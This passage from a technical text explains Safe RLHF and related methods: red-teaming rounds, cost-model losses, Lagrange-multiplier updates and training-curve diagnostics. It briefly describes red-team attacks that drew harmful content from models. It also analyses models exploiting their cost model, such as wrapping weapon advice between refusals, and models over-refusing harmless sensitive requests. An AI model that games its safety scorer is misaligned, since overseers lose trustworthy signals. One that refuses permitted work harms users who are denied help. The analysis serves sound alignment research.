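Dai and colleagues repeated the whole cycle three times, each time sampling responses from the most recently trained model. The model's responses soon differ so much from Alpaca's original ones that the originals become poor evidence about its behaviour. New samples also give annotators a chance to correct errors in the cost model that training has exploited.

As the model improved, it handled most of the original prompts safely, so labelling more responses to such prompts would have produced few harmful examples. From the second round, the researchers therefore added red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. They looked for weaknesses the existing prompts did not expose, added successful attacks to the training prompts, and set aside a selected tenth from each phase for evaluation.

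In several of the attacks, the model had learned the form of a safe response without the substance. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model opened and closed with a refusal but discussed suitable weapons in between. The second-round model rejected the idea that restricting education is beneficial when asked directly, but listed the advantages when told to explain them. The first-round model would not judge government officials by race when asked plainly, but it wrote a Python program that did so. In each case, what the model had learned from earlier examples did not carry over to a new form of request or response.

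The final model, whose training included prompts from such attacks, declined all three requests. That is an improvement, but it does not show that the model would resist a type of attack nobody had tried. In the education example, a student preparing for a debate might reasonably want the arguments for a bad policy, and annotators who label the list harmful teach the model to refuse that student too.

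### What near misses teach

Red-teaming is expensive because people have to search for each failure. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how much more a model learns from a subtle bad example than from an obvious one. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) measured this difference in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, using multiple-choice questions with known answers.

They trained two versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. One learned to produce correct answers to school science questions and the other learned to produce wrong ones. To choose among the answers to a new question, they compared the probabilities that the two versions assign to each:

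$$\text{score}(a) = \log P_{+}(a \mid q) - \log P_{-}(a \mid q)$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* is a possible answer, *P*₊ comes from the version trained on correct answers and *P*₋ from the version trained on wrong ones. The paper's example question is "What can a flower become?" Suppose the first version gives "a leaf" a probability of 0.35 and "a fruit" 0.30, so on its own it would wrongly choose the leaf. If the second version gives them 0.40 and 0.10, the scores are −0.13 for the leaf and 1.10 for the fruit, so the two versions together choose correctly.

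The original model answered 60.0% of the test questions correctly. Training on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66.3%, and adding a second version of the model, trained on an equal number of wrong answers, raised it to 81.2%. Most of the gain came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.7% with the version trained on correct answers alone and to 96.3% with both versions.

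Hamdan and Yuret then compared three kinds of wrong answer. When the question asked which substance is a compound and the right answer was table salt, a near miss was "salt water". An irrelevant answer came from another science question, and an unrelated one, such as "is playing the piano", came from a different test. Near misses raised accuracy the most, but even unrelated answers brought it to 70%, higher than correct answers achieved alone.

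A few hundred wrong answers cannot contain the facts needed for the test, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that the wrong answers helped bring it out. But the near misses in training and the wrong options in the test come from the same benchmark, so the second version may partly have learned what that benchmark's wrong options look like. Irrelevant answers from the same benchmark helped less than near misses, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The model also saw 25 correct examples before each test question, so even the runs trained only on wrong answers had access to some correct ones.

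The result supports collecting subtle harmful responses, but it applies only partly to harm. The two versions together had to pick the best of a few answers, one of which was always right. A cost model has to score each response separately, and all the available responses may be harmful. Wrong answers in science are also wrong however plausible they sound, whereas annotators may split evenly on a response that looks almost acceptable. The examples that could be most useful for training are therefore also likely to be the hardest to label.

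### A dataset whose lessons did not carry over

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) sets a separate constraint for each prompt. The model must give a standard refusal with at least a certain probability on every unsafe prompt, and with at most a certain probability on every harmless one. The researchers began with PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a Peking University dataset from Dai and colleagues' project, but in exploratory experiments the constraints did not generalise beyond the training data.

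They replaced it with examples from the larger BeaverTails. They kept only responses judged by at least three annotators, all of whom agreed, then drew 4,200 from each of three common categories: violence, financial crime and privacy violation. They set aside 200 per category for validation, which left 12,000 for training.

Hounie and colleagues changed the source of the data, the quality of the labels and the range of harms at the same time, so any of these changes could have helped. The new training set is itself modest in size, so the improvement doesn't show that the first dataset was too small. Restricting the data to three categories makes the task easier, because the held-out prompts come from the same three.

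Requiring annotators to agree unanimously removes many mistaken labels, but it also removes evidence about the boundary between harmful and harmless responses. If 95% of annotators would call a response harmful, three of them will agree 86% of the time, but if opinion is evenly divided, they will agree only 25% of the time. The filter discards most of the disputed cases, and the labels of those it keeps are determined by chance. A model trained on the remaining data may generalise well to other clear cases without learning much about where the boundary lies.

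Dai and colleagues' cost model scored 96% of the responses as harmless when the model trained with a separate limit for each prompt answered the evaluation prompts of the original dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30k. However, the two datasets draw many of their prompts from the same earlier collection, so this did not test the model on unfamiliar material.

Hounie and colleagues also used the labels to decide which prompts the model should refuse, although the annotators had judged responses, not prompts. A prompt that drew one harmful response may still have a good answer. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca's general instruction data, so a model could meet both limits by refusing anything about violence, fraud or privacy and answering everything else. Harmless questions on those three subjects, such as how to recognise a fraudulent email, would have made that shortcut fail during training.

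## Training the cost model

A cost model learns from annotators' harm labels and rankings to give each response a single score. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly its scores fit the data. Dai and colleagues combined the rankings and labels in one loss, so that a score of zero marks the line between harmless and harmful responses.

### One scale for rankings and labels

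For one pair of responses to the same prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1\,C(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2\,C(y_2)\big) + \frac{\mu}{2}\Big(C(y_1)^2+C(y_2)^2\Big)$$

*y*₁ is the response annotators ranked as more harmful, *y*₂ is the other one, and each *s* is a harm label, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

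The first term, the ranking term, is the Bradley–Terry formula again. It is small when *y*₁ scores well above *y*₂. The two label terms are small when each score has the sign that matches its label. The last term, a regulariser, penalises large scores of either sign, and the developer sets its strength, μ.

Dai and colleagues justify adding labels to a formula for comparisons by imagining a borderline response to each prompt, *y*₀, whose score is exactly zero. Each label then becomes a comparison with *y*₀. Calling a response harmful ranks it above *y*₀, and calling it harmless ranks it below. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a response is called harmful as σ(*C*(*y*) − 0), or σ(*C*(*y*)). A score of 2 means an 88% chance that an annotator calls the response harmful, and a score of −2 means a 12% chance.

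The labels also give scores for different prompts a common zero. Rankings alone don't set one, because annotators rank only responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves all the ranking terms unchanged.

Using one scale for both labels and rankings assumes that the scores that predict how people label responses also predict how they rank them. Suppose annotators call one response harmful 73% of the time and another 27% of the time, which gives scores of 1 and −1. The formula then predicts that 88% of annotators will rank the first as worse. The BeaverTails annotators agreed much more often on labels than on rankings, so scores that fit the labels may overstate how much annotators agree on rankings.

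### The loss for one pair

Suppose a partly trained cost model gives the instructions for the would-be serial killer a score of 1.5 and the refusal a score of −0.5. The table shows the loss for these scores and the loss after adding 2 to each, with μ = 0.01.

| Term | Scores 1.5 and −0.5 | Scores 3.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Label on the instructions (harmful) | 0.201 | 0.030 |
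| Label on the refusal (harmless) | 0.474 | 1.701 |
| Regulariser | 0.013 | 0.073 |
| Total | 0.815 | 1.931 |

Both sets of scores fit the ranking equally well, but the second set puts the refusal on the harmful side of zero, which more than triples the refusal's label term.

Without the regulariser, no scores for this pair minimise the loss, because moving them further apart always reduces it. With μ at 0.01, the loss is lowest when the scores are about 3.4 and −3.4. The size of the scores matters as well as their sign, because the constraint in Safe RLHF applies to the average score.

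For this pair, the ranking and label terms both raise the score of the instructions and lower that of the refusal. The terms conflict when both responses have the same label. If both are harmless, the ranking term raises the score of the worse one while its label term lowers it. If both are harmful, the ranking term lowers the score of the milder one while its label term raises it. About 85% of the pairs in the first round of Safe RLHF had matching labels, so the balance between these terms affects most of the data.

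### Turning a language model into a scorer

Dai and colleagues built the cost model from LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta with seven billion parameters, the same size as the policy. LLaMA's last layer scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. They replaced this layer with one with a single output and random starting values, and kept the rest of the trained network. The cost model therefore starts with what LLaMA learned from ordinary text, which could help it recognise the same content in different words.

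They trained the cost model for two passes through the data, on texts of up to 512 tokens. They kept the version that was most accurate on a reserved test set, and generally considered an accuracy above 75% acceptable. They report that changing the training settings made little difference when the data stayed the same.

### Accuracy over three rounds

Each round of Safe RLHF produced new responses, new labels and a new cost model. The table shows each model's accuracy alongside the pairs that Dai and colleagues collected in that round. The share of harmful responses is based on the pair counts, so a response counts once for each pair it belongs to.

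| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both responses harmless | 12,811 | 18,786 | 27,639 |
| Pairs with one of each | 4,837 | 5,398 | 3,688 |
| Pairs with both responses harmful | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |
| Share of responses labelled harmful | 51% | 30% | 11% |
| Ranking accuracy | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Label accuracy | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

Ranking accuracy hardly changed, but label accuracy fell by 11 points after the first round.

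The changing data may explain the fall, although this is an inference from the counts, not a finding of Dai and colleagues. By the second round, training had removed many of Alpaca's flagrantly harmful responses, and about a tenth of the prompts came from red-teaming, which drew out responses that were harmful in less obvious ways. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's next family of models, describes a similar trend in Meta's own comparisons, where annotators more often rated two responses as nearly equal once better versions of the chat model wrote them. However, the data were not the only change in Safe RLHF, since Dai and colleagues also raised μ from 0 to 0.01 after the first round.

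The cost model's 86% accuracy in the third round means much less if harmful responses were rare in the test set. If the test responses had the same mix as the collected pairs, a model that called every response harmless would have been right 88.5% of the time without ever detecting harm. With that mix, if the cost model were equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, about 56% of the responses it scored above zero would be harmless. Penalising the policy for those harmless responses could teach it to refuse harmless requests.

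Dai and colleagues also trained a single cost model on evenly balanced data from all three rounds. It classified 85.83% of responses correctly but ranked only 70.44% of pairs correctly. All these figures come from test data collected the same way as the training data, so they don't measure how the models would score unfamiliar kinds of harm.

### What rankings and labels each contribute

Dai and colleagues trained a model on the first-round harmlessness rankings alone to see what the harm labels add. It ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly but agreed with only 55.4% of the labels, little better than guessing. The scores of harmful and harmless responses overlapped so much that no other threshold would have separated them well. Adding the labels raised label accuracy to 95.62% and improved ranking accuracy by 5 points.

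Meta ran a similar test on the safety reward model for Llama 2, in which a higher score means a safer response. Adding a loss term for safety labels raised the model's detection rate for unsafe responses from 73.0% to 90.4%, but its accuracy at ranking a safe response above an unsafe one rose only from 93.0% to 94.3%. The model could already tell most of these pairs apart, so the labels probably helped mainly by correcting the zero point. The detection rate doesn't count false alarms, which can also increase when the zero point moves.

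The Llama 2 figures also show how hard it is to learn rankings between responses with the same label. Even with the added term, the model was right on 56.9% of pairs in which both responses were safe and 59.9% of pairs in which both were unsafe, where guessing would give 50%. The first Safe RLHF cost model must have done better if its test pairs had the same mix of labels as the collected pairs. Even if it ranked every pair with different labels correctly, it would need to be right on about 70% of same-label pairs to reach its overall accuracy of 74.47%.

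Dai and colleagues tested the value of the rankings by training a policy against an ordinary safety classifier, which learns only from labels. In GPT-4's comparisons with Alpaca, the policy became more harmless, but by much less than with the full cost model. Dai and colleagues explain that rankings give the policy a direction to improve in, while labels set the threshold. With rankings, a policy whose responses to a prompt are all harmful can still improve by moving towards the least harmful one. A classifier's scores may also vary among those responses, but it isn't trained to match them to the severity of the harm.

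Rankings can also expose a mistaken rule that fits every label, such as the keyword rule in the earlier example. That rule gives the same score to the harmful responses at levels 7, 8 and 9 of operational detail. If annotators rank level 9 as the worst of the three, followed by 8 and then 7, the keyword alone cannot explain the order. But the rankings do not rule out a cost model that uses the keyword to decide whether a response scores above or below zero and the level of detail to order the harmful ones.

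### An argument for labels alone

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that rankings do more harm than good and recommend training on labels alone. When annotators compare two harmless responses, they have to rank one as worse, and the ranking term raises its score. Pandit and colleagues claim that with enough comparisons, this effect outweighs the label and raises a harmless response's score above zero.

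Five responses to one prompt have five labels but form ten pairs, and the imbalance grows with the number of responses. In an example, Pandit and colleagues fix a very safe response's score at −0.9 and add a second harmless response that annotators always rank as worse. They give the second response ten ranking terms and five label terms, and find that the loss is lowest when its score is about 0.1, on the harmful side of zero.

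The counts do not match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. Five responses form ten pairs, but each response appears in only four of them, so it has four ranking terms. The published loss includes both responses' label terms with every pair, so each response's label is also counted four times. The number of responses therefore does not change the balance between ranking and label terms.

The direction of training at zero shows the difference. Suppose that all five responses are harmless, that the worst one has a score of zero, and that the other four have scores *C*ⱼ. If the loss counts labels once per pair, its slope with respect to the worst response's score is

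$$\sum_{j=1}^{4}\big[\,0.5-\sigma(C_j)\,\big]$$

When the slope is positive, training lowers the score. σ(*C*ⱼ) is below 0.5 whenever *C*ⱼ is negative, so the slope is positive if the other four scores are all below zero. The next table gives the figures when the other four scores are all −0.9, first with the published loss and then with a variant that counts each response's label only once.

| | Label counted once per pair | Label counted once per response |
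|---|---|---|
| Upward push from four rankings | 1.156 | 1.156 |
| Downward push from the label | 2.000 | 0.500 |
| Net push at zero | 0.844 downward | 0.656 upward |
| Score where the two balance | −0.45 | 0.70 |

The cost of the worst of the five harmless responses ends up halfway between zero and the costs of the others with the published loss, but well above zero with the variant, and higher than Pandit and colleagues calculated. Their warning therefore does not apply to the loss they criticise, though it is sound for a developer who removes repeated labels from the data.

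In the variant, the net push at zero is upward only because the other scores stay at −0.9. If they were all below about −1.95, the push would be downward there also. In real training they would move, since their labels and most of their rankings lower them. Scores of −3, −6, −9, −12 and −15 would give every label and every ranking a probability of at least 95%, so the labels and rankings do not inherently conflict. But the regulariser discourages such a wide spread, and a network cannot set each score independently because the same parameters produce them all. A trained cost model can still give a harmless response a positive score, but not because of the number of comparisons.

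A second example from Pandit and colleagues has a simpler problem. They score a harmless response −0.92 and a harmful one 2.61, which is the right order, and report a Safe RLHF loss of 12.2. But they put the harmless response where the formula expects the more harmful one, so the ranking term penalises the correct order. The loss is 0.44 with the responses in the correct positions. The swap alone doesn't explain the reported 12.2, because it raises the loss only to 3.96.

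### How well a label-only model works

Pandit and colleagues also built a label-only cost model, which does not depend on these calculations. They took a seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and trained its last six layers and a new output layer on 2,500 prompt-response pairs. The pairs included ordinary harmless responses, harmless responses containing sensitive terms, and harmful responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). People labelled a response unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user's apparent intent.

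They then had a model trained with Safe RLHF answer 1,000 prompts and scored the answers with both cost models. Their own cost model marked 786 answers as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 714 of those. The Safe RLHF cost model marked only 94 as safe, and the reviewers agreed on 86. The reviewers agreed with about 91% of each model's safe labels, but the Safe RLHF cost model must have flagged at least 628 answers that the reviewers considered safe.

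That is far worse than the 84% to 96% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured. It is also surprising because Safe RLHF trains a policy to keep its average cost below zero, so the policy should seldom write responses that its cost model flags. The prompts may have differed greatly from those in Safe RLHF's training data, or Pandit and colleagues may have applied the scores differently than Dai and colleagues did. Pandit and colleagues attribute the errors largely to alarming keywords.

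The comparison does not show whether removing the rankings helped, because the two cost models differ in their starting network, training examples and labelling standard as well as their loss. Pandit and colleagues deliberately included harmless responses with sensitive terms, which could also improve a model trained with rankings. Isolating the effect of the rankings would require training both kinds of model on the same responses. Dai and colleagues' test with a plain classifier comes closer to this and favoured keeping the rankings, but they measured the trained policy, not the accuracy of the scorer.

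Disagreement among annotators is a better argument for using labels alone. If two people give the same ranking only two-thirds of the time, many ranking terms push scores in the wrong direction, and labelling new responses might be a better use of annotators' time. However, a label-only model loses information about severity. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest labels with several levels of harm, which would restore some of it. They also note that 2,500 examples cannot cover the full range of harmful responses.

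### Safety scoring at DeepSeek

DeepSeek used labels alone on a much larger scale, training the safety scorer in *DeepSeek-R1* on 106,000 prompts, more than 40 times as many examples as Pandit and colleagues used for their model. The safety and helpfulness scorers both have R1's architecture with an added output for the score, and DeepSeek trained each for one pass through its data.

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. The helpfulness scorer rates only the final answer, but the safety scorer also rates the reasoning. Dangerous details in the reasoning can therefore lower the safety score even if the answer omits them.

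During training, DeepSeek also assigned each general prompt to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and only the matching scorer rated the response. Dai and colleagues apply both scores to every response, so a refusal to a dangerous-looking prompt still loses reward for being unhelpful. DeepSeek's method doesn't penalize unhelpfulness on safety prompts, so only prompts in the helpfulness set could push the model to answer harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

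In the final stage of reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the policy against the two learned scorers only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training could lead the policy to exploit the scorers' mistakes.

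## Maximising helpfulness under a limit on average harm

With a reward model and a cost model ready, developers can train the policy. Ideally, Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \ \text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An ordinary language model can't meet this condition exactly, because it gives every possible string of tokens a nonzero probability, and a single string with a cost above zero breaks the condition. Developers can't check it either, because they only see the responses that the policy happens to produce.

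This is why Dai and colleagues limit the average instead. The policy has to maximise *J*ᵣ, its average reward, while keeping *J*, its average cost plus the margin *d*, at or below zero. In the formulas below, these appear as

$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d$$

The margin *d* gives developers some control over how often the policy responds harmfully, but the share of harmful responses it permits also depends on how the cost model spreads its scores. Suppose harmless responses all score −5 and harmful ones all score 5. With *d* at 0, up to half of the responses could be harmful. With *d* at 3, the average score has to be −3 or lower, so at most 20% could be. If harmless responses scored −15 instead, the same margin would allow up to 60%.

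### A price on harm

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, turns the limit into a price. For each unit by which the average cost exceeds the limit, the policy loses λ units of reward:

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = J_R(\theta) - \lambda\, J_C(\theta), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make *L* as small as possible. If the policy is over the limit, the opponent can raise λ forever and *L* falls without end. If the policy is under the limit, the opponent can do no better than set λ to zero, which leaves *L* equal to the reward. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the most helpful one within the limit:

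$$\max_{\theta}\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[J_R(\theta) - \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

For any fixed λ, the best policy has a known form once the objective includes the drift penalty. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give it as the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards responses that have a high reward and a low cost:

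$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In the earlier example of the would-be serial killer, the instructions have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. Suppose these are the only two responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and β is 1.

| λ | Probability of the instructions | Average reward | Average cost |
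|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 7.79 | 4.79 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.131 | 28.6% | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1.01 | −1.99 |

A λ of 1.131 brings the average cost to zero, but the policy still gives the instructions more than a quarter of the time. No policy could meet a limit of −3, because even the refusal has a cost of −2, so λ would rise forever. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, rule out such unreachable limits with Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to be strictly under the limit. A model that refuses everything will often satisfy this condition.

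Nobody can compute the tilted policy directly for a real language model, since that would mean summing over every possible response. Dai and colleagues instead make small changes to the policy and λ in alternation.

### Updating the policy and the multiplier

They update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, estimates how much better or worse than expected each token turned out, and makes the better tokens more probable. To keep one batch of responses from changing the policy drastically, PPO removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one update (10% in Safe RLHF).

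Each response has two scores, which the update blends into one:

$$\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{1+\lambda}$$

At a λ of 0.5, the reward has two-thirds of the weight and the cost has one-third. At a λ of 2, the reward has one-third and the cost has two-thirds. Without the division by 1 + λ, raising λ would make the updates larger as well as more cautious. Dai and colleagues also put half of the drift penalty into each score, so its weight after the division is β/2 for any value of λ.

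The multiplier then moves according to the average cost:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\, \lambda\, J_C$$

The learning rate α sets the step size, and a moving average of recent cost scores estimates *J*. Updating ln λ instead of λ keeps λ above zero. The extra λ on the right comes from the chain rule, because the derivative of the penalty λ*J* with respect to ln λ is λ*J*.

In the second round, the limit on the average cost was −3, so *d* was 3. The multiplier λ started at 0.5, and α was 0.04. If the average cost is +1, *J* is 4 and ln λ rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.08, which takes λ to about 0.542. If the average cost is −5, *J* is −2 and ln λ falls by 0.04, which takes λ to about 0.480. An average of −1 would also raise λ because it is above the limit, even though the cost model counts a response with a cost of −1 as harmless.

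Because λ appears in its own update, it changes faster when it is high. If the average cost stayed at +1 (*J* = 4), λ would double from 0.5 in seven updates and pass 30 after fourteen. If the policy stayed equally far below the limit (*J* = −4), λ would take about twelve updates to halve from 0.5. With λ at 0.05 and *J* at 4, the first update would raise λ by only 0.8%. So if λ has shrunk during a long safe period, it rises slowly when harmful responses return.

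### What each setting trades away

Dai and colleagues changed several settings between rounds:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate of λ (α) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Drift coefficient (β) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on instruction examples | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Lowering the limit to −3 leaves room for the cost model's errors but makes the policy less helpful. If scores mean what they do in the cost model's loss, an annotator would call a response that scores −3 harmful about 5% of the time. Useful answers on sensitive subjects may well score −1 or −2, and each of them pushes the average over the limit. The policy can compensate by refusing more often or by padding its answers with reassurance.

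A high starting λ makes the policy cautious from the first update, possibly before it has learned which requests it can answer, while a low one allows more harmful responses early on. A larger α corrects violations sooner but makes overshooting more likely, especially because the moving average lags behind the policy's current behaviour.

A larger β preserves more of the reference model's fluency, but also more of its undesirable behaviour. The second round used the final model from the first round as its reference, so the drift penalty did not limit the total distance from Alpaca, the starting model.

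The last row of the table gives the weight on ordinary training with Alpaca's instruction examples, which continued alongside PPO. These examples show the model answering requests, so they probably discourage blanket refusal. They also pull the policy back towards the style of the original model, which gave harmful answers to about half of the evaluation prompts.

### Results over three rounds

Human annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the figure was 2.45%. Dai and colleagues also asked people to compare responses from different models, and used the results to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The final model scored 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps mean people would prefer the final model about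 89% and 80% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

These results from 2023 showed that the method could work on a small model with plenty of room to improve. Alpaca was based on LLaMA-7B, which was already a generation old when the paper appeared, and training covered only single questions and answers. The evaluation prompts came from questions written for the 14 harm categories, public datasets, and prompts set aside from each red-teaming phase. The researchers kept the public prompts out of training, but the red-teaming prompts came from the same people and the same kinds of attack as the training prompts.

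Dai and colleagues also don't report how many harmless requests the final model refused. The rise in helpfulness doesn't show this, because their instructions for GPT-4 counted politeness, depth and engagement towards helpfulness, so a long, courteous refusal could be rated above a clumsy answer. The instructions for harmlessness said a safe response should "bring more helpful information", so GPT-4's instructions partly mixed two qualities that the researchers had separated for their annotators.

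Some of the final model's refusals are also poor answers. It refused to describe the ideal murder weapon because "it is against the law to possess a weapon used in a crime", which is not true in general, and then suggested counselling. Misinformation about the law is one of the 14 harm categories, so a strict annotator could have marked this refusal as harmful.

### Fixed weights against adaptive ones

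Instead of updating the multiplier, a developer could fix one weight ν and maximise *R* − ν*C*. Dai and colleagues tried this with seven weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each resulting model with Alpaca. The two lowest weights favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

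This result is harder to explain than it looks, because in theory a well-chosen fixed weight could do as well as an adaptive one. If the multiplier settles at some value, the final policy should be close to the best policy for that value as a fixed weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this fact to reduce the problem to a search for one number.

The right value may not have been among the seven weights tested. In the example of the serial killer, raising λ from 1 to 2 cuts the probability of the instructions from 50% to 0.1%, so a developer who tried only those two weights would miss the policy that just meets the limit. The change should be more gradual for a real policy, which answers many different prompts, but the gaps between 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are still wide. The order of training could also matter. An adaptive weight can be high while the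 policy is unsafe and fall later, and these changes affect the final policy because training stops before it reaches its theoretical best.

The multiplier's practical advantage is finding the weight in one run. When the prompts or the cost model change, as they did in every round of Safe RLHF, the right weight changes too, and a developer who uses a fixed weight has to search again.

Pandit and colleagues propose a fixed weight that applies only to the excess:

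$$\max_{\theta}\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\{J_C(\theta),\, 0\}$$

The penalty is zero when the average cost is below the limit, so λ can be chosen much less precisely. In the two-response example with a limit of zero, an ordinary fixed weight would have to be 1.131 to bring the average cost to the limit, but with this penalty any λ above 1.131 does so. Lowering the cost further doesn't reduce the penalty, so even a λ of 10 doesn't make the policy always refuse.

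Pandit and colleagues also state that if rewards lie between −*R*max and *R*max, a λ of at least *R*max/ε guarantees an average cost within ε of the limit. This bound appears too small by a factor of two. Suppose a safe response has a reward of −1 and a cost exactly at the limit, while another has a reward of 1 and a cost 0.15 higher. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a λ of 10. The second response then earns 2 more in reward and adds only 1.5 to the penalty, so the best policy chooses it and exceeds the limit by 0.15. A λ of 20 would prevent this.

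The guarantee also describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. In practice, the researchers use a moderate λ without calculating *R*max. They acknowledge that their limit still applies to average harm.

### How failures look in the training curves

During training, developers can plot the average reward, the average cost and λ. Four kinds of failure should leave different traces, although one of them looks like success:

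| Failure | Average cost | Multiplier | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Crosses the limit again and again | Rises and falls, a little behind the cost | Rises and falls with the cost |
| Limit out of reach | Levels off above the limit | Rises faster and faster | Falls |
| Refusing everything | Far below the limit | Falls towards zero | Falls and stays low |
| Exploiting the cost model | Under the limit | Steady or falling | Rises |

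Oscillation comes from the alternating updates. While the policy is over the limit, λ keeps rising. By the time the policy is safe, λ is higher than it needs to be, so the policy becomes overcautious. Then λ falls too far and harmful responses return. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which one side picks *x* to maximise the product *xy* while the other picks *y* to minimise it. The solution is *x* = *y* = 0, but if both sides move at the same time in steps of 0.1, each step takes them 0.5% further from it, and after 100 steps they are 1.6 times as far away as when they started. The average of their positions can still approach the solution, but a developer has to release one particular model, usually the last.

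A drift penalty makes the policy more stable but doesn't remove the problem. In a second example from Li and colleagues, a policy chooses between two responses under a limit, and the reference model is already the best policy. With a step size of 0.6, the standard updates oscillate without converging.

Their remedy is to anticipate the next change in *J*. In their test on a language model, they update λ using twice the current value of *J* minus the previous one. If *J* falls from 4 to 3, the update uses 2, so λ rises more gently because the cost is already coming down. With the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, this kept the policy within the limit, while the standard method ended up less safe. However, they chose settings to make the standard method unstable. The learning rate was about five times that of Safe RLHF for the policy and at least twelve times as high for λ. The test shows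 that oscillation can happen with a real language model, but it doesn't show that oscillation harmed the original Safe RLHF model. In Dai and colleagues' plot of their first round, λ fell once the policy met the limit, as intended.

When Liu and colleagues trained a language model with only 70 million parameters on data from the Safe RLHF project, their combined objective fell and then levelled off. This is weak evidence that the model met the limit, because a combined objective can level off while the cost is still too high. Developers therefore need to plot the cost separately. The proof of convergence by Liu and colleagues doesn't cover the ordinary Lagrangian, because it assumes that the objective curves downwards as λ changes, and the ordinary Lagrangian is a straight line in λ.

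A policy that refuses everything should in principle recover, because λ falls and the reward for helpfulness comes to dominate. But PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. Dai and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt. If the policy refuses a kind of request 99.9% of the time, both responses will be refusals 99.8% of the time, leaving no helpful answer to reinforce. They sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes rare responses somewhat more common.

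The curves can also hide refusals that affect only some subjects. If the policy answers questions about recipes and homework well but refuses every question about medicines, the average reward may hardly change. A separate curve for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects would show these refusals.

When a policy exploits the cost model, all three curves can still look normal, because the cost curve is made from the scores that the policy has learned to lower. The first-round model's answer about murder weapons, which put a discussion of weapons between two refusals, may be an example. Dai and colleagues regard such answers as an intermediate stage towards a model that is both helpful and harmless. But the refusals could also have lowered the cost while the content raised the reward, and the researchers don't report the scores needed to check this. Developers need new human labels or a held-out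 scorer to detect this failure.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's safe-completions method, which Yuan and colleagues describe, has no multiplier that could oscillate, because its reward is simply helpfulness, *h*, times safety, *s*. Taking logarithms makes the comparison with Safe RLHF easier:

$$\ln(h \cdot s) = \ln h + \ln s$$

This is a sum in which safety has a fixed weight of one, but a clear violation counts as infinitely bad. Safe responses to other prompts can't make up for such a violation, although they can under a limit on average harm.

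The method still allows some risk, because reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 but might be a clear violation, while a refusal with some alternatives has a helpfulness of 0.4 and is certainly safe. The full answer has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a violation is below 56%. A developer who finds too many violations can lower the limit in Safe RLHF, but has to change how the scorers grade responses when the reward is a product.

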